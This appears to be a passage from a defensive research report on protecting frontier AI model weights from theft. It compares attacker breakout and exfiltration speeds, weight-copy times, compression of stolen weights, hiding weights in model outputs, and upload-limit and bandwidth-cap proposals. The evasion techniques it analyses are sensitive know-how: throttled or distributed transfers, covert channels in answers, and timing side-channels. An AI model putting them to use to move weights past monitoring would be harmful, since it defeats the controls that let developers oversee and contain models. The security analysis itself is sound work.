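An exercise at one agency doesn't show how common these failures are. CISA also chooses which exercises to write up, and one that the defenders won on the first day would offer fewer lessons. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a second exercise, requested by an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, in which the red team took over a domain controller (a server that manages logins for the network) and a dashboard for industrial equipment. This happened even though one might expect an organisation that volunteers for a test to be better prepared than most.

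### What gave them away

FireEye is the only victim in these cases that clearly discovered the intrusion through its own routine monitoring, and its business was investigating intrusions. The companies that found BRICKSTORM in their backups also discovered it themselves, but they needed to know what to look for. The agencies hit through SolarWinds probably depended on FireEye, and the agency in the SILENTSHIELD exercise learned the full story from the intruders. F5 could belong in any of these groups. This looks worse than Mandiant's overall figures for 2025, in which 52% of organisations noticed the intrusion first, but there are too few cases here to establish a rate, and they were all famous ones.

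Even FireEye's success depended partly on chance. The intruders needed a second phone to get past the login codes, and FireEye could ask one employee whether the phone was theirs. If the intruders had stolen a login that was already active, as BRICKSTORM's users often did, there would have been no new phone to ask about.

The amount of data leaving the network was not the first sign of an intruder at FireEye or in the backup searches. We don't know whether it was in the other cases, so outgoing data may sometimes expose a spy. There is stronger evidence that defenders can miss large amounts of it. They missed 6.5 terabytes leaving one of APT1's victims and 8 gigabytes leaving the US agency in an afternoon, and Mandiant found in 2013 that such misses were normal.

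When outgoing traffic did arouse suspicion, its destination seems to have mattered more than its volume. The Solaris administrators examined the server to which the team's software was connecting. After the exercise, the agency began to check for servers that were making unusual connections to the internet, and to block them. Yoder and colleagues recommend a similar check for BRICKSTORM. An appliance's management address should contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer, so a connection to any other address is very suspicious, however little data it carries. CISA recommends applying the same principle to whole networks by defining normal traffic and treating everything else as suspect, and RAND asks for something similar at SL4.

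## How fast do intruders move once they are in?

The hackers who visited FireEye for three hours and then stayed away for a week were slow on average, but an intruder can move very fast during a visit. The best-known measure of that speed is CrowdStrike's breakout time.

### What CrowdStrike counts

CrowdStrike's average includes only intrusions in which the intruder moved from the first machine to another and CrowdStrike saw enough to time the move. From 2021 on, the published averages cover only intrusions by criminals. According to IT World Canada, the 2021 figure is for hands-on intrusions, in which attackers work inside the victim's network themselves instead of relying entirely on malware.

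| Year | Average breakout time | Intruders counted | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | all | — |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | all | — |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | criminals | — |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | criminals | — |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | criminals | 2 minutes 7 seconds |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | criminals | 51 seconds |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | criminals | 27 seconds |

The averages since 2021 come from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026). In 2018, CrowdStrike based its response target on the average for intrusions in 2017, which was 1 hour 58 minutes. The 2018 average, from BizTech (2019), covers spies and political activists as well as criminals, so it isn't directly comparable with the later figures.

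The latest drop, from 48 minutes to 29, is a 40% reduction in time. CrowdStrike calls it a 65% increase in speed, which is correct if speed is the inverse of time.

The record breakout time has fallen even more steeply. CrowdStrike (2024) timed the fastest breakout of 2023 at just over two minutes, and Hurley (2025) reports 51 seconds for 2024. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says it is only a matter of time before the fastest attacks take seconds or even milliseconds. Records show what is possible, but they are a poor measure of a trend because a larger sample of intrusions is more likely to include an extreme case.

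The typical criminal probably breaks out in less than the average of 29 minutes, since a few slow intruders can raise the average considerably. OODA Loop's *Attacker Breakout Time Now Less Than 30 Minutes* (2021) provides rare data on the spread. The average was then 92 minutes, but in more than a third of intrusions the attackers broke out within 30 minutes. If the 2025 times had the same spread relative to their average, more than a third of criminals broke out within about nine and a half minutes.

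OODA Loop also reports that the average had fallen by 67% in a year, which implies an earlier average of about 4 hours 40 minutes. But according to IT World Canada, the 2021 average of 98 minutes was slightly higher than the 2020 average. These are hard to reconcile, even if they refer to different twelve-month periods. The implied figure is also very close to the 2018 average for all types of intruder, so the 67% fall may partly reflect a change in which intruders were counted. The series from 2021 onward is safer to use.

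Even that series could fall without any criminal getting faster. Suppose ten intruders would need 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 minutes to break out, and a defender isolates every compromised machine after 65 minutes. Only the six fastest intruders break out, and their average is 35 minutes. If the defender learns to isolate machines after 35 minutes, only three break out, and the average drops to 20 because the defender improved. This effect may explain some of the fall from 98 minutes to 29, but we can't tell how much from the averages alone.

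### Are states faster or slower?

CrowdStrike (2019) published averages by country for 2018, in what appears to be the only public comparison of its kind.

| Intruders | Average breakout time, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Russian state | 18 minutes 49 seconds |
| North Korean state | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Chinese state | 4 hours |
| Iranian state | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| Criminals | 9 hours 42 minutes |

CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) argues that breakout time is a good indicator of skill. Anyone with enough money can buy knowledge of a secret software flaw, but that doesn't give them a practised team. CrowdStrike's comparison covers intrusions in which it detected lateral movement and could tell who was responsible.

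CrowdStrike admits that the result also depends on the victims, because an intruder can cross a badly defended network quickly. It expects this effect to shrink over time, since the groups attack many industries and regions. But if the Russian groups tended to choose weaker victims than the Chinese groups did, that would explain some of the gap between 19 minutes and four hours, however many cases CrowdStrike averaged.

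The ranking is also out of date. Criminals were the slowest group in 2018, but by 2025 their average breakout time had fallen to a twentieth of what it was. Nobody has shown whether state hackers sped up as much, or at all. Still, Russian state hackers in 2018 broke out ten minutes faster on average than criminals did in 2025. Russian state hackers also carried out the SolarWinds intrusion, in which they left long gaps between visits. Even an intruder who plans a long stay has a reason to move beyond the first machine quickly, because its owner might notice something wrong and have it cleaned.

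More recent figures on states cover how soon they use a newly disclosed flaw to get into a network, but not how fast they move once inside. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that two Chinese groups launched attacks within 24 hours of the disclosure of a critical flaw in a web application, and that it found activity linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after another flaw was disclosed. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, which means that attackers start, on average, a week before a fix is available. A state may therefore be inside the network before the victim can install a fix.

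According to Kutscher, some spies stay on a router or a similar device and read the passwords and other data passing through it, without moving on to workstations or servers. Such a spy has no breakout time, so a new ranking by country would leave out some of the most patient intruders.

### From first access to stolen data

Security companies publish several other times that are easy to confuse with breakout time. These times start and stop at different events, and some are medians while others describe only the fastest attacks.

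| What happens | Time | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| One criminal group breaks in and another takes over | 22 seconds | median, 2025 |
| An intruder moves to a second machine | 29 minutes | mean for criminals, 2025 |
| An intruder gets in and begins to take data | 72 minutes | fastest quarter of attacks, 2025 |
| An intruder reaches the servers that control logins | 3.4 hours | median, 2026 report |
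| An attack begins and data leaves | 73 hours | median, 2025 report |

The shortest time in the table, Mandiant's 22 seconds, measures how quickly one criminal group passes its access to another after breaking in, not how fast an intruder moves through a network. Some criminals specialise in breaking in, for example through malicious advertisements, and hand their access to another group that carries out the ransomware attack. In 2022, the median time between the break-in and the hand-off was more than eight hours. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is hardly anything left to hand over. The measure doesn't apply to an intruder who does both jobs, because there is no hand-off.

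The hand-off time matters to a company that finds a minor infection. In 2022, staff could deal with a routine malware alert a few hours later and still expect to be ahead of the ransomware group. Kutscher now recommends treating such alerts as high-priority warnings of a second intrusion. He reports that 30% of ransomware attacks in 2025 began with access that somebody else had already gained, twice the share in 2024.

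To show how fast criminals can be, CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes a theft with no sign of a breakout. A group that CrowdStrike calls CHATTY SPIDER persuaded an employee of an American law firm to give it access to a workstation through a remote-support program. After 2 minutes 44 seconds, the group started a file-transfer tool, but a firewall blocked the connection. Ten seconds later it opened Google Drive instead, and at 4 minutes 3 seconds it began sending files there.

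CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its press release that exfiltration in this case began within four minutes of access. The group then spent almost 82 minutes trying to send files to Google Drive, and CrowdStrike's analysts detected the activity before the group had finished. Defenders therefore had hardly any warning before the transfer began, but they had more than an hour to act while it was under way.

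CHATTY SPIDER takes files only from the first machine it enters and the shared folders it can reach from there, so it has little reason to move to another machine. Thefts like these probably don't count towards the average breakout time, however fast they are. In August 2026, CrowdStrike reported another case, in which criminals stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. A thief who takes over the account of an AI researcher with direct access to the weights could also skip lateral movement.

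Palo Alto Networks found that attackers took 72 minutes to get from first access to exfiltration in the fastest cases of 2025. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* gives 285 minutes for the year before, but it omits the word "fastest", which makes 72 minutes look like the norm. A chart title in Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds* (2026) refers to "first-quartile attacks", meaning the fastest quarter, so at least three quarters of the attacks took longer than 72 minutes.

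The security company Sophos (2025) reports a median of 72.98 hours between the start of an attack and exfiltration, about sixty times as long as the previous figure, which is in minutes. Both can be right, because the previous figure describes the fastest attacks, while Sophos's is the median of a different company's cases from an earlier period. Three days is probably the better guess for planning against an ordinary criminal.

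In the same cases, Sophos found a median of 2.7 hours between exfiltration and detection. If Sophos counts from the first byte sent, a victim whose data took ten hours to transfer would have had about seven hours left to stop it. If it counts from the last byte, the typical victim found out after all the data had gone. Under either reading, an AI company could take longer to detect a thief who doesn't use ransomware, because some of these victims probably noticed the attack only when the criminals set off ransomware after taking the files.

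Sophos (2026) reports that an intruder needs 3.4 hours to reach Active Directory, the system that manages logins and permissions in many office networks. *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (Help Net Security, 2026) notes that this fits within a single work shift. An intruder who controls Active Directory can give themselves almost any user's permissions on the network it manages. If it also manages access to the weights, the intruder has completed most of the steps needed to steal them within hours of breaking in.

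Sophos also reports that 79% of exfiltration takes place outside business hours. Thieves who ignored the clock would produce nearly the same figure, because a 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside it. Criminals do seem to choose their timing for ransomware, since they launch 88% of it outside business hours. Either way, most thefts happen when few people are at work, so response times measured on weekday mornings don't show how quickly a company would respond to most thefts.

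### Would a thief of model weights be this fast?

The 29-minute average is for criminals who got beyond the first machine, mostly in ordinary business networks. That step is a small part of the way to the weights. Mandiant's red teams take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, so 29 minutes would be less than half a percent of that time.

An AI company can slow a thief's progress toward the weights by segmenting its network, which means dividing it into parts and allowing only approved traffic between them. We can't estimate the delay by multiplying the 29 minutes for the first move by the number of boundaries, because later moves may be much harder. The first move is often easy because the thief finds a usable login on the first machine, but the boundary around the weights may require another account, a particular device or a colleague's approval. Getting past it could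 take weeks or be impossible.

Each boundary also gives the defender another chance to notice the thief. If a thief has to cross four boundaries and has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm at each, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. This is true only if the four chances are independent, which they may not be. For example, a thief with a login that works everywhere could cross all four without looking unusual.

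That exception is common. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in how logins and permissions were managed played a material part in nearly 90% of its investigations. Wrongly configured systems or gaps in security coverage helped the attackers in over 90% of incidents. A boundary drawn on a network plan may therefore not delay a thief for as long as its designers intended. However, these percentages come from companies that suffered a major incident, and companies with good segmentation may be less likely to suffer one.

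A state may also move slowly because it has no reason to hurry. Weights stay valuable for months, and a cautious spy can wait for the right login instead of trying ten machines in an hour. Such a spy might take hundreds of times longer than the criminal average. A defender who planned only for 29-minute breakouts might look for bursts of activity and miss an intruder who logs in twice a week.

The fastest cases still matter to a defender because intruders partly choose their pace and can change it. CISA's red team saw that administrators were investigating its software and reinstalled it elsewhere. A spy who noticed the same thing while close to the weights might take whatever they could reach that night. Defenders would not be able to judge how much time they had left from the spy's earlier months of patience. Thieves can also plan around a known response time, as Schwartau's jewel robbers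 did when they gave themselves two minutes because they knew how long the police would take.

The fastest recorded intruder reached a second machine in 27 seconds, and no analyst can read an alert, understand it and isolate a laptop that quickly. CrowdStrike's own target allows a minute for detection alone. To protect the weights from such an intruder, either a program has to block the move automatically or the machines within easy reach of the first one must not lead to the weights.

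But a fast breakout doesn't reduce the amount of data a thief has to copy. At the law firm, the criminals needed four minutes to start a transfer and were still transferring data more than an hour later. If a thief reaches the weights before anyone notices, the defender has until the copying finishes to stop the theft.

### What AI-run intrusions change

Security companies disagree about how much AI has sped up attacks so far. Palo Alto Networks reports the fall from 285 minutes to 72 under a heading about AI compressing the attack timeline, and says attackers use AI to look for targets, write phishing messages and carry out parts of the attack. CrowdStrike also links the shorter breakout times to AI, and counts 89% more attacks in 2025 by groups that use AI.

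Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) takes the opposite view. It says the meaningful difference many people had predicted AI would make to attacks in 2025 "just didn't happen", apart from better phishing and similar scams. Kutscher is closer to Sophos. He describes malware that queries a language model during an attack, but he doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

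The breakout figures don't show whether AI has made intruders faster. The average breakout time fell by 14% in 2022, before generative AI was in wide use, then by 26% in 2023, 23% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. The last drop is the largest, as one would expect if AI had begun to help, but stolen logins and remote-support programs would also save attackers time. Some of the most striking speeds of 2025 can be explained without AI. The law firm theft, as CrowdStrike describes it, involved a persuasive phone call and ordinary software, and the hand-off time fell sharply because criminals prepared their tools in advance.

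Tests suggest that AI could make attacks faster. FIR Risk's *E81*, a briefing on the Palo Alto Networks report, cites simulated attacks in which AI assistance cut the time to exfiltration to 25 minutes, about a third of the 72 minutes for the fastest real attacks. The comparison is rough because FIR Risk is a secondary source and a simulated victim may be easier to steal from than a real one.

AI can also take over more of an intrusion than it did in these examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Some state groups may move slowly because they have many targets and few skilled staff, and AI could remove that limit. A group that moves slowly to avoid notice could keep the same pace and use AI to watch more victims at once.

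An automated attacker also doesn't need to sleep, look up a command or wait for a colleague to start a shift. The pauses between steps therefore shrink first, and defenders lose some of the time they now have to catch up. Automation doesn't speed up steps that depend on the victim, such as waiting for an employee to log in on Monday morning or for a reviewer to approve a change after 24 hours.

The growing use of AI inside companies gives defenders more to check. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the number of possible threats flagged because of activity by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, grew 2.5 times as fast as the number flagged because of activity by people. (CrowdStrike's blog post on the same report says instead that the number for agents was 2.5 times the number for people.) Much of this activity may be harmless work by a company's own agents, and CrowdStrike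 says it has become harder to tell from an attack. An AI company is likely to have more of these agents than most companies, so its analysts may need longer to recognise an intruder who moves as fast as a program.

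## How long does it take to copy a frontier model's weights, and can the copy be slowed?

However quickly a thief reaches the weights, the file still has to travel. Copy time depends on the outgoing data rate and on the size of the file, which is a simple product:

size = number of parameters × bits per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers that make up a model's weights, and its storage size is measured in bits. A byte is eight bits, so a line that carries one gigabit per second (1 Gbit/s) takes eight seconds to send one gigabyte (GB).

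Companies that keep their weights secret rarely publish parameter counts, so open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a better guide to size. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. For a frontier model, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, in a calculation modelled on GPT-4. That comes to 3.6 terabytes (TB), which is within RAND's range.

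| Outgoing rate | 100 GB | 500 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 46 days | 93 days |
| 10 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 2.2 hours | 11 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 67 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 100 Gbit/s | 8 seconds | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |

These times assume that the thief sends data continuously and that nothing else uses the connection, so a real copy would take somewhat longer. Copying a 3.6 TB model takes 3.6 times as long as the times in the last column, or 8 hours at 1 Gbit/s and about 11 months at 1 Mbit/s.

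The transfer rate makes much more difference than the size of the weights. At 1 Gbit/s, a company that took the full 71 minutes allowed by CrowdStrike's target would cut the connection four minutes after a 500 GB copy finished. At 100 Gbit/s, the copy would finish within the one minute the target allows for detection. At 1 Mbit/s, the defender would have more than six weeks to stop the copy, but a patient thief could wait that long. APT1 kept up about twice that rate for ten months.

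A thief probably can't use a network connection's full bandwidth. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief limits the transfer rate to avoid detection until the copy is complete. This gives the thief a reason to make the copy smaller, because a smaller copy takes less time to transfer at the same rate.

### What shortens the copy

Large AI services run the same model on many servers. If a thief controls a hundred of them and each leaks 1 Mbit/s, for a total of 100 Mbit/s, a 500 GB copy takes 11 hours instead of the 46 days it would take from one server. Each server sends only 5 GB, so software that adds up the traffic of all hundred would have a much larger change to detect than software that watches each server separately. Limits on each server would still let the total rate rise with the number of servers the thief controls, unless the line they share is also limited.

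Storing each parameter in fewer bits also makes a model faster to copy. Developers often do this with the weights they serve to customers, because it makes the model cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly serve models at half or even a quarter of their original size. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama 3 70B takes up 35 GB instead of 140 GB. A thief who reaches an inference server may find the smaller version already there.

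Someone inside the building who can plug in a drive that writes at 4 Gbit/s can copy a terabyte in 33 minutes without creating any outgoing network traffic. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker is not physically present. The copy times in the table are of little use for estimating how quickly an insider with access to the machines could copy the weights.

An attacker could also save time by copying only part of the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, but RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough for some models. If RAND is right, copying could take only a quarter of each time in the table.

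### How far can a thief compress the weights?

A thief can compress a model's weights further than a company can, because the company has to answer customers quickly and well. The thief can accept a copy that is damaged and slow to unpack, as long as it can be repaired later on the thief's own hardware. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the copy can get under these conditions by compressing the weights, unpacking them, and training the model a little more to repair the damage.

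The experiments used two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B. Each was scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which random guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4% |
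| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2% |
| | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues describe the copy of the smaller model at 1.15 bits as 16 times smaller than the original, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. The copy lost only 1.6 percentage points on the exam. The repair took a billion tokens of training text, about 0.01% of what Alibaba used to train the original model. Random weights scored 25.6% after the same extra training, so the compressed copy had kept what the model knew rather than relearning it during the repair.

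The exam score makes the copy look better than it is, however. The researchers also measured how well the models predict ordinary web text. The loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means the probability given to the word that actually came next fell by about a third on average. That may matter more than a point or two on a multiple-choice exam to a thief who wants a model that writes long programs.

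The larger model degraded much more, losing 22 percentage points at 1.52 bits per parameter, about half of its lead over random weights. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, so we can't tell whether it is harder to compress or needed more repair. At 2.26 and 3.01 bits, it did about as well as a copy made with an existing compression method. The new method's advantage appears at the heaviest compression, where the damage is also greatest.

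In the paper's summary, Brown and colleagues report 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the upper end of that range is indirect. They compressed Llama 3 70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, or 160-fold, which would fit the whole model into less than a gigabyte. The decompressed weights were still close to the originals on average. But they didn't run full tests of what the model could still do, and small errors in billions of weights can add up to bad answers. Their argument that larger models are easier to compress relies on the same measure of error.

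A 16-fold reduction is therefore a reasonable planning assumption, although nobody has shown it on a frontier-size model. Treating 16-fold as the limit is risky, because an attacker with a state's budget could afford far more repair training than these experiments used, and compression methods will probably improve. But a model compressed 160-fold may be useless to the thief.

Compressing the weights also takes a lot of computing on the servers where the victim stores them, and Brown and colleagues concede that a defender might notice. They suggest that the thief could compress and send one piece at a time to keep the load low. In the example of the theft that began on a Monday, the thief would do this work during the six hours spent preparing the copy, or while sending it.

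A company may be able to make its weights slightly harder to compress. Brown and colleagues retrained a small model so that its parameters had less in common with each other, and measured a noisy improvement of 3 to 10%. If this means a thief has to send up to a tenth more data, an 11-hour copy would take up to about 12 hours.

They also tested regularly reshuffling the weights, which rearranges them without changing the model's answers. Pieces stolen before a reshuffle wouldn't fit pieces stolen after it, so this would hinder a slow thief most. They found a way to undo the rearrangement with little computation for a single layer of a small model, but relearning the whole model the same way was much harder. A thief with enough hidden disk space on a compromised server could also avoid the mismatch by saving one complete version of the weights and sending that.

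### Copying through the model's answers

Suppose the defender inspects all outgoing traffic and allows only answers to users. A thief who controls the inference server can still open accounts with the service and hide pieces of the weights in the answers to those accounts. Brown and colleagues calculate how long that would take:

copy time in days = size of the compressed copy ÷ (data per user per day × number of the thief's accounts × share of the data that can carry stolen bits)

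They assume a service with 100 million daily users, 200,000 of whom the thief controls, and let the thief use a tenth of the data in each answer. They consider both of the thief's shares plausible upper limits. With their figures for a 3.6 TB model, the formula gives these times.

| What a user receives each day | Full copy | Copy 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
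| the text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| the text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| all of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The right-hand column uses half a bit per parameter, which Brown and colleagues call extreme. Their smaller test model lost 8 percentage points at a similar level of compression. The paper then uses the copy time to calculate the chance of detection.

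The type of output a service sends matters even more than compression. A video service gives a thief nearly 40,000 times as much room to send out weights as a text service with the same number of users. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the language model from the machines that produce images, speech and video. The server with the valuable weights would then send out only text and instructions, so a thief on that server would face the limit in the first row, even if the customer receives a video. The separation works only if the connection between the machines also has low bandwidth.

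### Greenblatt's upload limit

The defender can also limit outgoing data instead of inspecting it. Ryan Greenblatt argued for this in 2024 in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. In the strongest version of the proposal, the defender caps the total data that may leave the inference servers over the model's life at less than the size of the weights. Then even a thief who controls every server and waits for years can't get the full weights out over the network.

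But answers to customers have to leave over the same line. Greenblatt proposes compressing them with a second, weaker model, whose theft would do less harm. This model would run both in the inner data centre, alongside the strong model, and in an outer data centre that deals with customers.

1. The outer data centre receives a question and passes it inward.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
3. The inner data centre compares the answer with what the weak model would have predicted, and sends out only the information needed to correct the prediction.
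4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weak model to rebuild the full answer and sends it to the customer.

Words that the weak model predicts with high confidence take almost no data to send. The customer's question doesn't need to be sent back out, and the strong model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. If the strong model writes several drafts, only the chosen one needs to be sent.

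Greenblatt hopes to compress the model's output to a tenth of a bit per token. Fabien Roger got below one bit per token in an experiment with small models, but his results suggested that reaching a tenth would probably take further measures, such as training the strong model to write text the weak one can predict.

That factor of ten can determine whether the scheme works. In the Alignment Forum version of the post, Greenblatt takes GPT-4 to be about 1 TB when compressed and extrapolates to a future model of 100 TB. If that model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. The books would take up 10 TB at a tenth of a bit per token, well below the size of the weights, but 100 TB at one bit per token, the same size as the weights. If the model were only 1 TB, the limit would fail in both cases.

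Greenblatt also gives a more general reason to expect the two quantities to be similar. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt doubts that a company's best model will process more than ten or a hundred times that number in use, because that much demand would justify training a better model. If the model writes only as many tokens as it saw in training, then at a tenth of a bit per token its output comes to 2 bits per parameter, an eighth of a 16-bit copy. If it writes a hundred times as many, its output comes to 200 bits per parameter, more than twelve copies. The true figure is probably well below 200 bits, since models read more tokens than they write.

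A total limit of two bits of answers per parameter is too high if the thief can compress the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, as Brown and colleagues did with their smallest model. Against a thief who compresses that well, the limit could allow only about one bit per parameter. Greenblatt expected thieves to compress the weights by some constant factor, but the book example includes no compression beyond what is already in the 100 TB figure.

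Greenblatt, who claims no expertise in security, gives the proposal a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads is at least a useful line of defence. In a later note, Greenblatt finds the strategy somewhat less compelling because companies have begun to favour smaller models. The note includes a guess, made with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had 100 billion parameters, which would take up 200 GB at 16 bits each. But these models also do more of their work in reasoning that customers don't need to see, which partly offsets the problem.

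A reader made a related objection in the LessWrong discussion of the post. If each session with a 640 GB model leaks 128 bytes, leaking the whole model would take over forty years at ten million sessions a month, but only about five months at a billion a month. A popular model is therefore harder to protect this way than an obscure one of the same size. Someone replied that total uploads probably are comparable in size to the weights, and that the method makes little sense without this assumption.

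A limit on uploads may slow a thief even when total uploads exceed the size of the weights. Greenblatt argues that a thief would struggle to take over most of the permitted traffic, because customers would notice damaged answers and a flood of fake customers would attract attention. The thief would then have to wait until total uploads reached many times the size of the model.

If the limit on outgoing data is a setting on the compromised servers, the thief can change it. Greenblatt instead proposes a data centre with one entrance and a cable that physically cannot carry data above a certain rate. Several independent devices would count the outgoing data. Some would be built from unusual parts and have no internet connection, with a display for staff to read. Guards would search people on their way out. The designers would also have to deal with information sent outside the data itself, for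 example by sending a message slightly early or late to stand for a one or a zero.

None of this stops an intruder from using the model where it is. Someone who controls the inference servers can run the model for their own purposes and needs to send out only the results. Greenblatt considers this considerably less bad than losing the weights, because the intruder has to stay inside a network where the defender may still find them.

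### From proposal to practice

RAND's study of weight security also includes hardware-enforced limits on output, though the experts RAND consulted disagreed about them. Anthropic has implemented an early form of such limits. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures in place when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's policy required the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological weapons.

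Anthropic's more than 100 new controls include limits on outgoing bandwidth, which it describes as "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices. Its report gives neither the 2025 limit nor the target, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long a copy would take.

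Anthropic reports a benefit that doesn't depend on the size of the limit. Before introducing one, staff had to find out which data was leaving and why, and this helped with detection and response. That seems likely, given that in the SILENTSHIELD exercise one team had investigated odd outgoing traffic for weeks without the security centre knowing. But the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover state attackers who single out Anthropic, or insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. These are the most patient thieves, and the insiders also have a way around the network.

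Anthropic promised in its announcement to keep improving the limits, and the full report mentions that the company might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no outside connections. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small-scale trial of isolated networks with a few restricted remote connections. In May 2026, the company was sceptical that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the first phase of the trial from May to September. In October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built prototypes, mainly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had not focused on the accompanying physical security. It planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The October update gives no figure for outgoing bandwidth either.

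*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, goes further. It places the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks within a larger network that is itself cut off from the internet, and uses hardware to cap the rate at which data can leave an enclave. A non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies wrote the draft, which sets out what companies would have to start building now to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

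Anthropic's limits are meant to give detection enough time, while the cap in the SL5 draft should prevent the theft even if nobody detects it. The cap would make *T* in the inequality *D* + *R* < *T* so long that the stolen model would no longer be worth having when the copy was complete, so even a *D* of many months would be short enough. Thiergart and colleagues still ask for monitoring as a supplement to the cap.

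According to the draft, a cap on outgoing data works only if the weights are substantially larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Where they aren't, it calls for other controls. To keep the output small, it suggests moving data-hungry systems into the enclave, removing the model's reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries of results. The draft doesn't yet specify how low the cap should be.

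### How low would the cap have to be?

If the defender wants a theft to take at least a year, the cap is the size of the copy divided by the roughly 31.5 million seconds in a year.

| Size at 16 bits per parameter | Cap, if the thief takes the full copy | Cap, if the thief shrinks it 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB | 25 kbit/s | 1.6 kbit/s |
| 500 GB | 127 kbit/s | 8 kbit/s |
| 1 TB | 254 kbit/s | 16 kbit/s |
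| 3.6 TB | 913 kbit/s | 57 kbit/s |

To keep a 1 TB model safe for a year, the cap must be about 0.25 Mbit/s, or 16 kbit/s allowing for compression. If a company overlooked compression and chose 0.25 Mbit/s, the model would be safe for only 23 days. If the 160-fold compression of Llama 3 70B proved usable and worked equally well on this model, the 0.25 Mbit/s cap would protect it for a little over two days.

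These figures are for weights stored at 16 bits per parameter. If the company's 1 TB file stores each parameter in 4 bits, a thief who needs about one bit per parameter can shrink it only 4-fold, and the cap is 63 kbit/s. It is therefore better to calculate the cap from the number of parameters and the fewest bits per parameter at which the model still works than from the file's size.

A public service sends far more than the cap of 0.25 Mbit/s would allow. In Brown and colleagues' example, 100 million users each receive ten pages of text a day, which averages 278 Mbit/s, about 1,100 times the cap. Their example may be high for the date of their source. Greenblatt cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, a fifth as many as in the example. That would still be more than 200 times the cap, without counting images, speech or video.

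Greenblatt's compression would cut the 278 Mbit/s of text to about 0.8 Mbit/s at a tenth of a bit per token, or 8 Mbit/s at one bit. For a 3.6 TB model, 0.8 Mbit/s is just within the cap for a full copy, but about fourteen times the cap for a copy that the thief has shrunk 16-fold. So a hard cap could protect a very large model with a public text service for a year only if answers compress as well as Greenblatt hoped and weights compress much less than Brown and colleagues found.

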